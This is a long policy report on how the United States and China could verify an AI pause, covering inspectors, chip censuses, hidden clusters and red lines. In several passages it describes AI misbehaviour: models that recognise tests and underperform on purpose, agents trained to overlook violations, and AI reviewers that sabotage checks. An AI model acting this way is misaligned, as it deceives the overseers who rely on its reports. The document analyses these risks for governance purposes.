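Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their tap device in a few months. The early-2026 analysis suggests that putting one of the three stronger measures into use would take about a year, and that governments might have more robust on-chip security features after about two years of work. Cankaya's design goals are a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors.

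Companies could introduce some checks without any treaty. Some chips can run a model in a protected area and sign a statement of which code is running there. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), companies could, within two to three years, comply with a requirement to run inference this way. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can link those outputs to specific weights. Such signatures could help a domestic regulator or a customer, but a rival government could rely on them only if it trusted the chip's manufacturer.

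The estimates differ mainly because they cover different things. Building one demonstration device could take a few months, even if two hostile governments would need several years to attack the system, repair it and install it in all their large data centres. Cankaya's draft leaves out secure installation and does not yet include a way to power the sealed computers without giving them another way to send information out.

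## Could inspectors inside the companies do the checking?

Sealed computers and network taps would let two rival governments check each other without exposing their secrets. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) instead accepts that exposure and proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would walk through offices and data centres, question employees, and have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip activity. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security.

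Both researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Their plan is so far only an essay, but they argue that governments could start without any new inventions.

### How an inspector would notice a training run

AI companies already save logs of the jobs they run, and according to Choussat and Khoja most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. These records suggest how an investigation might proceed, though their essay does not describe one step by step. The figures here are invented.

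Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and is not allowed to train AI models on them. Its job log records who started each job, which program ran, how many chips it used and how long it ran. The log lists 90,000 chips as serving customers all week. The inspector compares this with the billing records and finds that, at normal speed, 75,000 chips would have been enough to produce all the tokens customers bought.

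The other 15,000 may have an innocent explanation, such as free users or slow software. The inspector therefore looks for signs of training, such as jobs that regularly save new versions of a model's weights, or bursts of heavy traffic between pods. The inspector then examines the program, because code that adjusts weights differs from code that only runs a model. Finally, the inspector visits the racks and questions the engineers who started the jobs.

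The company could explain away any one of these findings, but to hide the run it would have to make the job log, the bills, the stored files and the employees' accounts all agree. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a case in which nuclear inspectors benefited from this difficulty. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital treatment rooms. But the shipping documents gave a different purpose, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that inspectors later judged was very likely a secret reactor.

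Small experiments are much harder to notice than large runs. Choussat and Khoja suggest starting with the jobs that use the most computing. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers came up with around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. That is under 0.01% of the example company's chips. Scher suggests having an AI system screen all of a company's code and research documents. He also suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, so that a company could not easily excuse an unregistered experiment as a mistake.

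### What inspectors could judge

The strongest argument for inspectors is that they could enforce rules that a bandwidth cap cannot. For example, they could check whether post-training tasks teach programming, computer use or medical diagnosis, and test the model before and after post-training. Choussat and Khoja would allow training that makes a model harder to misuse, and narrow scientific work in fields such as medicine, as long as general capabilities did not rise much.

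These tests would often be inconclusive. Scher notes that researchers still cannot predict well how a change in training will affect a model's abilities, and that models can increasingly detect tests. An unexpected improvement would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

Inspectors could also examine AI research done by AI. They could read what the company's agents had been asked to do, which the hashes from a network tap do not show. Choussat and Khoja would limit how long agents may work alone and forbid them from starting training runs. Inspectors would monitor how much computing the company uses to run models for itself.

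The inspectors would need AI to search the material, because there would be far too much for people to read. Choussat and Khoja suggest using either trusted outside systems or the company's own agents. The company's agents would be a poor choice if the government were determined to cheat, because their developer could train them to overlook violations. Scher warns that even an independent AI reviewer might be tricked or sabotage the check.

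### Is new technology really unnecessary?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher counts interviews and whistleblower channels among the easiest measures to introduce. Money should not be a serious obstacle. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, had about $150 million for verification in 2022, or 1.5% of the price of one $10 billion data centre.

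It is less clear whether inspectors could catch a government that is actively deceiving them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical inspections as deployable now, but cites a judgement that the most demanding level of AI audit, which is designed to detect such deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI and that any checks must protect their secrets. Choussat and Khoja are more optimistic, largely because they are willing to expose the companies' secrets. Whether their plan could start now therefore depends mainly on whether both governments would accept that exposure.

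### How much secrecy is left to lose?

Choussat and Khoja think inspectors would add little to the risk of losing secrets. Employees already change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and a foreign state can bribe them, hack the company or plant spyware in its equipment. They write that inspection "wouldn't represent much of a change from the status quo". This is the weakest part of their case, because they describe plausible ways to steal secrets but give no evidence of how much either country has obtained.

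Scher agrees that companies probably cannot keep out a well-resourced state, and that a valuable method may be a small idea that is hard to protect. But he thinks that if companies stopped publishing and leaking their methods, outsiders would have to rely on open-source knowledge, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Since the leading American companies are so closely matched, a lead of several months is worth protecting.

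Inspectors could also learn more than someone who stole the company's files, because they could ask an engineer which of perhaps fifty recorded experiments worked. Even if both countries had the same access, the one with the better methods would reveal more than it learned. These methods would lose some commercial value during a halt but regain it afterwards, and a state planning a secret training run could use them immediately.

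The inspectors would not need copies of the weights, and an agreement should bar them from having any. But anyone who saw as much of the company as its security chief does would learn where its defences were weak. Choussat and Khoja also propose that if a country refuses inspection, its rival could poison its training data or attack its chips. A government that planned for such attacks would struggle to persuade the other to admit its inspectors.

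The IAEA's record is more encouraging. States feared that its inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and Japan pushed for strict confidentiality rules. In 1998 the agency reported that it had handled a very large amount of sensitive information since 1970 without a substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure. But its inspectors work for an international body, not a rival government. An agreement on AI could copy that arrangement, or let an automated reviewer read the code and report only violations.

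### Closed sites, false records and expelled inspectors

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* objected that national security agencies would not let inspectors into their classified sites. Another participant replied that governments could respond as they would if inspectors were barred from a uranium enrichment plant, and treat the refusal as grounds for pressure or sabotage. But armed forces have legitimate reasons to hide ordinary inference, such as analysing intelligence. If every classified cluster counted as a violation, neither government would be likely to sign. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would at least reduce the number of disputed buildings.

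At open sites, the inspectors would read records that the company's own software produces, and a company working with its government could show them a false set. START I, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, offers a partial precedent. Each side had to share almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, notes that each side also had to supply the equipment and formatting details needed to interpret the data. But both countries could check the data by other means. Recomputing sampled requests in sealed facilities would provide a similar check on job logs, but only once the technology was ready.

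Interviews help only if some employees are willing to talk or are bad at lying. Baker and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how effective interviews and whistleblower programmes would be. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Inspections could also expose customers' secrets. To confirm that a busy chip is serving the public, inspectors may need to see samples of users' requests, which could include medical records or legal advice. Automated classifiers could search this material for signs of AI research and pass only suspicious cases to a person. The company would still have to prove that the classifiers covered all its traffic, which Scher considers a major challenge.

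Inspectors would also take personal risks. Many German drug inspectors refuse to visit China because its tightened anti-espionage law is so vague that an audit could count as spying, according to a German industry association cited in the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology. China had not arrested any Western drug inspectors at the time of the report, but it can stop suspects from leaving the country. American inspectors reading a Chinese AI company's code would need explicit legal immunity.

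Governments can also ignore what inspectors find. The IAEA discovered that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Diplomacy failed, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty several years before it acquired nuclear weapons. Under whole-lab inspection, an inspector with read-only access could report a forbidden run but not stop it.

### What nuclear inspectors were allowed to see

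Choussat and Khoja argue that if Americans and Russians could count warheads at each other's bases, inspectors can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. A team could arrive with as little as 32 hours' notice. The host opened the front of a missile to show the warheads under a soft cover, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Under the earlier START I, escorts accompanied the inspectors everywhere and checked their equipment.

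The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, saying it would still respect the limits, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

| System | Frequency | What inspectors see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 18 inspections a year | Number of warheads and launchers | Warhead design |
| Monitoring at missile plants | Continuous, with 30 monitors | Large objects leaving the plant | Everything inside the plant |
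| IAEA safeguards | Typically every 1, 3 or 12 months, plus random visits | Quantities of nuclear material, seals, camera footage | Some commercial secrets |
| Whole-lab inspection (proposed) | Continuous | Logs, code, messages, computing records | Little, unless an agreement adds exceptions |

An inspector can count covered warheads without seeing their design, but cannot judge whether code contains a forbidden training method without reading it. The monitoring at missile plants is closer to a network tap, because the monitors lived nearby and checked what came out but never entered the factory.

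Baker concludes that nuclear history justifies qualified optimism about verifying limits on AI training, provided that engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and governments set up a limited system that they can strengthen later. Nuclear inspections also expanded in stages. The Soviet Union rejected them in the first arms talks because it feared espionage, accepted them for intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and later accepted them for long-range missiles. The United States and China could similarly begin with a few data centres and leave the companies' research offices for later.

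### Minutes and months

The IAEA schedules its visits to detect diverted nuclear material before it can be made into a bomb, which takes time. A data centre can switch from inference to training within minutes, because the operator only has to start a different program. Weekly checks would still find a frontier pre-training run well before it ended, but a day of fine-tuning could start and finish between them.

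The other difference is that nuclear violations can leave lasting physical evidence. Missing plutonium is still missing when inspectors arrive later, and they can find traces of uranium by wiping a cloth over a surface, as they did at three suspected sites in Iran. After a training job ends, the chips can serve customers again, and the evidence consists of logs, which the company controls, and a set of weights that fits on a few disks. To catch short jobs, inspectors would need a continuous record that the company cannot alter, such as the hashes from a network tap. Creating that record requires some of the technology that whole-lab inspection was supposed to avoid.

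Inspectors with wide access can also miss activity in nearby buildings. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons before 1991, and did some of the work in buildings beside the facilities that the IAEA was inspecting. Governments responded by creating agreements that let inspectors request access to almost any location in a country, often with 24 hours' notice. Even so, in 2021 the agency was still working out whether 60 of the 132 states with such agreements in force had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

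## Could either side hide a training cluster?

Checks on declared data centres are worth little if a government has enough AI chips elsewhere. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, sending new chips to monitored sites, and finding undeclared chips. They think the third is the most likely to become impossible as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

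### Counting chips from the factory onwards

A chip census would start with the manufacturers, because there are few of them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and ASML's records show which factories have the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could compare these companies' records with those of chip designers, server makers and buyers, then look for the recorded serial numbers at declared sites.

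Suppose a designer sells a chip that uses six stacks of memory. The figures here are invented and cover one year.

| Record | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Memory stacks delivered, divided by six | 1,050,000 |
| Chips packaged | 1,000,000 |
| Chips sold to named buyers | 980,000 |
| Chips found at declared sites | 930,000 |

Either defective memory or a secret packaging line might explain the first gap of 50,000 chips. The 20,000 unsold chips should be in a warehouse, where inspectors can count them. Another 50,000 chips reached a buyer and then disappeared. The buyer may say they broke, so the agreement should require owners to keep broken chips until an inspector has seen them.

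The records also have to name the real buyer. Huawei obtained more than two million advanced dies through shell companies, according to the Institute for Progress, so a factory's records can misidentify its customers even when the quantities are correct.

Epoch AI has attempted something like a census of frontier AI chips from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Governments that could demand sales records and enter buildings should do much better.

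If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only need to search for chips made before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. Governments could make a later census easier by recording production and sales now, even without agreeing to a pause.

### Signs of an undeclared data centre

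Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 MW and usually has tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, so a cooling tower would make it stand out. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,000 square metres have one.

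A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. They warn that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

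Satellite images are less useful for counting the chips in a building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. The true cooling capacity can be double or half the estimate. A government could therefore hide undeclared chips in a declared data centre, where satellites would show nothing unusual and only an inspector could count them.

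Satellite images can still expose false claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and finds that the announcements did not match the construction at either site.

Electricity use is another clue. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. A data centre's demand stays fairly flat, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A government could place its chips beside a smelter or keep them off the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on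 some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. They add that methods for detecting underground construction may not reveal whether it is for a data centre.

A rival can take satellite images without permission, but a cheating government would control the airspace needed for aerial surveys and the utilities that hold electricity records.

The people who build and run a secret cluster may be harder to control. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies begin with the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden research, then look for suspicious hiring and payments. Agents could pose as recruiters for a covert project to see who accepts, or as customers to see who would rent chips to such a project. Better lie detection would make interviews with officials more useful. Whistleblowers and defectors could reveal a site that satellites would miss, but a small site employs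 fewer people who might talk.

Taking all the methods together, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to conceal them. If a government did try, outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

### How many chips might be missing?

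The most optimistic estimate is that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. It comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, in which the two governments jointly monitor AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some writing to the scenario, reports the figure. The largest data centres are too big to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the other chips.

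The size of the missing 1.5% depends on what it is a percentage of. Astral Codex Ten applies it to each country's own chips. But a passage from the group's supplement on covert projects, quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, gives the hidden amount as a share of the world's computing. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% interval assumes that the United States carries out the group's policies competently.

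ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million worldwide. On those figures, 1.5% of China's computing is 42,000 H100-equivalents, while 1.4% of the world's is 280,000, or a tenth of China's total. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and the median estimate for the secret project is 1.5 million. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

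Past intelligence estimates suggest a wider margin of error. The early-2026 analysis that proposed three thresholds for detecting reinforcement learning compared estimates of hidden military assets, such as tanks and warheads, with the numbers that later became known, and found a median error of about 15%. Its author expected chips to be easier to count than missiles, but still thought it would be hard to rule out the 5% of hidden computing that the thresholds allow for.

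The table applies these percentages to each country's stock. The American total is an assumption, at three-quarters of the world's computing.

| Share hidden | China, from 2.8 million | United States, from 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 42,000 | 225,000 |
| 5% | 140,000 | 750,000 |
| 15% | 420,000 | 2,250,000 |

The 15% row is the least certain. A median error means that half of the estimates were further off, and an estimate can be too high as well as too low. The Federation of American Scientists' *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads* reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency's projections of China's stockpile were consistently higher than those of other agencies, sometimes extraordinarily so. Outside analysts still struggle to check such numbers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) could not reproduce the Pentagon's current warhead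 count from the forces that outside analysts could observe. An overestimate could also damage a pause, because Washington might accuse Beijing of hiding chips that do not exist, and Beijing could not prove that it didn't have them.

Whether hidden clusters of these sizes would be dangerous depends on what they would be used to train. Fithian estimated that GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If each of those chips was worth two or three H100s, a similar run would need 200,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. A Chinese project with 42,000 H100-equivalents would take several times as long, but one with 420,000 could finish sooner than OpenAI did.

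Older frontier models are within reach of much smaller clusters. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The rate for one chip is:

3 × 10²⁹ ÷ (27 × 10⁶ × 100) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP per day

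At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 90 days. The rate exceeds what an H100 can do in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the run might take two or three times as long. Even so, a cluster near the limit of what satellites can detect could match the compute used to train a frontier model of early 2025 in less than a year.

### Smuggled chips

Many advanced chips in China arrived despite American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is somewhat higher than other estimates, including one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, though the ranges overlap. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that large-scale smuggling should be expected, given China's long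 history of evading controls and the advantages of American chips over those Chinese buyers can get legally.

Investigators can follow part of this trade through public documents. C4ADS, an American non-profit that traces illicit supply networks, found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers containing restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan. C4ADS says the company also sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. A separate C4ADS study, *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, often in large orders for many different products. The study shows that the method works, but 56 chips is a tiny number compared with Epoch AI's estimate.

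Chips smuggled into China are hidden from the US government but not necessarily from the Chinese government. Many are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, and Beijing could order their owners to declare them. Washington would find it hard to judge whether the declaration was complete. If Beijing declared 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's range would be consistent with that being the full total, but also with Beijing having kept back another million.

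Legal sales only partly solve this problem. The United States now licenses exports of Nvidia's H200, but the Institute for Security and Technology says the conditions are difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. A seller's records would show how many H200s entered China, but inspectors would still have to find out where they went.

### Chinese companies using chips abroad

A Chinese company can also train a model on chips that never enter China, for example by renting them from a data centre in Malaysia. ChinaTalk includes this remote access in its 2.8 million and lists it among the largest sources, along with computing from domestic companies. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes remote access. The US House Select Committee on China describes dependence on foreign cloud computing as one consequence of China's weakness in chip manufacturing.

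A census limited to American and Chinese territory would miss these chips, and one that recorded only owners would list them under the cloud provider. Inspectors would therefore need to know where each chip is, who owns it and who uses it. The user is the hardest to identify, because a customer can rent through a shell company and change providers within days. American companies could also rent chips abroad, so Beijing would have as much reason as Washington to want other countries included in the census.

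Chips in South-East Asia may still be easier to find than chips in China. Many arrived through legal sales, and the host government might let inspectors in. But public information about foreign data centres is incomplete. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, notes that some countries deliberately underreport their computing infrastructure, and that the gaps are especially serious for projects in China.

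### Chips made in China

TSMC's and Nvidia's records would not cover chips that China designs and makes itself. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Each wafer holds many dies, so SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it used all this capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Expected production is far lower, at fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 in 2026, according to the estimate cited by the Institute for Security and Technology.

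Counting wafers would not be enough to verify that output, because a factory could exaggerate the number of faulty dies. Suppose SMIC used 10,000 wafers a month for AI chips, with room for 60 dies on each, or 7.2 million dies a year. If it reported that 30% of them worked when the true figure was 40%, it could divert 720,000 working dies without declaring them. At two dies per chip, that would be enough for 360,000 chips, though each would be weaker than the best American ones.

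Inspectors could prevent this by watching the tests and checking that the factory destroys rejected dies. They could also compare the number of finished chips with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory. Neither method would help with chips made before the inspectors arrived. An agreement would also have to cover the factories that Huawei, according to SemiAnalysis, is building for itself.

### Secret American chips

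China would have a different problem checking the United States. American companies disclose a lot about their data centres in permits, financial reports and announcements, but the intelligence agencies do not. According to the OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, the US government approved a secret $9 billion package to help agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency acquire AI chips and infrastructure.

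If half of that money went on chips at $40,000 each, it would buy about 112,000, slightly more than the minimum that Fithian gives for Astra. Nothing in the summary suggests that the agencies plan to train a frontier model. But Beijing could not confirm from outside that they had no such plan, and Washington would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into the buildings.

### Many small sites

A government might spread its chips over many small sites instead of building one large cluster. Training methods that rarely exchange data between sites make this more plausible than it was a few years ago. But the largest successful decentralised run so far has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and it used proper AI chips. Ordinary phones and computers are an unlikely substitute. *Plan A* estimates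 that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could organise in secret.

A country could split AI chips equal to 100,000 H100s across 1,000 sites, with 100 H100-equivalents at each. Each site could fit in a container, and neither satellites nor electricity records would reveal it. But every site would need deliveries, repairs and a network connection, and its staff might talk. If each site had a 0.1% chance of being discovered in a year, independently of the others, a rival would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one, by the formula used for sampled records.

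If a hidden cluster were split across 1,000 sites, finding one of them might not prove much. The government hiding it could claim that the hundred undeclared chips found there belonged to a university that had forgotten about them, and its rival would then have to show that the other 999 sites existed.

Negotiators would also have to set the size below which inspectors could ignore a group of chips. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires monitoring above 16 H100s and prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At Epoch AI's rate, 16 H100s would need about a year and a half to reach that ceiling, so ignoring smaller groups carries little risk. But the 16-chip limit would bring many universities and small companies under inspection, and satellites only become reliable at detecting clusters more than 600 times larger.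 For most sizes between those two thresholds, inspectors would depend on sales records and informants.

A higher limit would be easier to enforce but would leave more computing unmonitored. With a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents, anyone could legally assemble enough chips to repeat a training run the size of Grok-3's. Any limit would have to apply to all the chips that one company or government controls, because otherwise an owner could keep 15 H100s in each of 10,000 buildings and declare none of them.

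## What would the red lines forbid?

Before inspectors can look for violations, the two governments have to agree on what counts as one. Proposed red lines limit four different things.

| What the line limits | Example | Trigger | Who could notice a breach | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Number of operations | Inspectors at the data centre | Split the run or use better algorithms |
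| What a model can do | No model that can carry out a major cyberattack alone | Test result | Anyone who can test the model thoroughly | Train the model to fail the test |
| What developers do | No AI system builds its successor without human approval | Work inside a company | Employees and in-house auditors | Have a person approve plans without reading them |
| What states do with AI | No AI control of nuclear launches | Decision inside a government | Hardly anyone outside the armed forces | Keep a person who merely confirms the machine's advice |

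### The size of a training run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed limits on the size of training runs in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² FLOP and the relevant ceiling would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

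All further training of a model that existed before the agreement would count as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running the released models, but the drafters think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

Both ceilings are far below the size of current frontier runs. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, more than 10²⁶ FLOP, is over 100 times the ceiling for a new model. For GPT-6 Astra, Fithian's estimate of more than 100,000 chips for four to six months allows a rough calculation. Suppose each chip is worth two or three H100s, and each H100-equivalent performs between a third of Epoch AI's daily rate and the full rate:

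200,000 × 120 days × 0.37 × 10²⁰ ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

300,000 × 180 days × 1.1 × 10²⁰ ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The table compares runs of various sizes with the ceilings. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, come from the draft treaty.

| Proposed run | FLOP | Compared with its ceiling | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model the size of GPT-6 Astra | 9 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁷ | 900 to 6,000 times | Banned |
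| New model the size of Grok-3 | More than 10²⁶ | More than 100 times | Banned |
| New model the size of gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 times | Banned |
| New model the size of DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times | Banned |
| Smaller new model | 5 × 10²³ | Half | Monitored |
| Post-training of an existing model | 5 × 10²³ | 5 times | Banned |
| Post-training of an existing model | 5 × 10²² | Half | Monitored |
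| Small run of either kind | 5 × 10²¹ | Far below | Free |

A company could therefore keep selling a frontier model but could not train a replacement of the same size. The drafters chose a low ceiling partly to allow for better algorithms, and cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a run at the ceiling could match Grok-3 after a little over four years (3⁴ = 81). A single discovery could shorten this. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

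The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They mainly fear superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues saw no technological hurdles to defining limits on computing, but thought limits on abilities still needed significant work.

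The draft counts reinforcement learning and large searches over training settings as training, so a developer could not leave them out of the total. But a developer could get around the ceilings by splitting a run, because the ceilings apply to each run and there is no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Twelve post-training runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would together exceed the post-training ceiling, although none would need approval. Negotiators could prevent this by setting a lifetime limit for each model that also counts the training of any earlier model it was made from.

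Distillation would be harder to count. A developer could have a frontier model write training data for a small one, and the small model might gain far more ability than one would expect from its own training run. The definition of a training run covers computing that adjusts weights, so the computing used to write the data beforehand might not count.

The treaty's technical body could also exempt larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. Inspectors would have to make sure that a model described as medical was not a general-purpose model with some medical data added.

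### What a model can do

A capability limit applies however much computing the model used. Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines in Beijing in March 2024, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). IDAIS stands for International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between researchers. Under the proposal, no AI system should:

- be able to make copies of itself, improve itself or build systems of similar or greater ability unless people explicitly approve and help
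- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines

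Some of these lines are easier to test than others. Evaluators can ask a model to attack a simulated company network and see whether it succeeds. They would struggle to decide when an increase in influence becomes "undue", and that line covers a system's actions as well as its abilities. The line on deception is there to protect the others, because a model that can reliably mislead its testers can also hide its other abilities.

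The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. They presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. A later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, proposes that developers demonstrate compliance to their own country's authorities. A rival government would still need a way to check those authorities' conclusions.

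In September 2025, *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the campaign, which more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have joined. The organisers deliberately don't endorse a specific list. Their examples include bans on releasing uncontrolled agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, on systems that replicate themselves without permission, and on systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control.

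The campaign has so far produced more discussion than commitments. The organisers hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would set out a clear list. Their account, written between the two events, describes six workshops and contact with diplomats from over twenty countries, but no agreement between governments. The same six concerns came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. In July, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) listed a new UN dialogue and the New Delhi Declaration among the past year's developments, both well short of the enforceable agreement that the campaign requested.

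### Why passing a test proves little

Breaking into a test network proves that a model can do it, but failing doesn't prove that it can't, because the model might succeed if the testers used other methods or made more attempts.

Suppose a model can complete a certain attack once in every 1,000 attempts, and evaluators let it try 300 times. The chance that they never see it succeed is:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

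The evaluators would probably report that the model lacked the ability. But a criminal who ran 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, and could do so using inference alone.

Better methods can also bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on a critical test. New tools or a small amount of extra training could have the same effect. Evaluators would therefore need to retest existing models regularly during a pause, even if their weights had not changed.

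A model may also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, or its developer may have trained it to do so. IDAIS suggests that developers could supplement test results with quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. These would be much stronger evidence, but researchers do not understand large models well enough to predict how one will behave in situations unlike its training.

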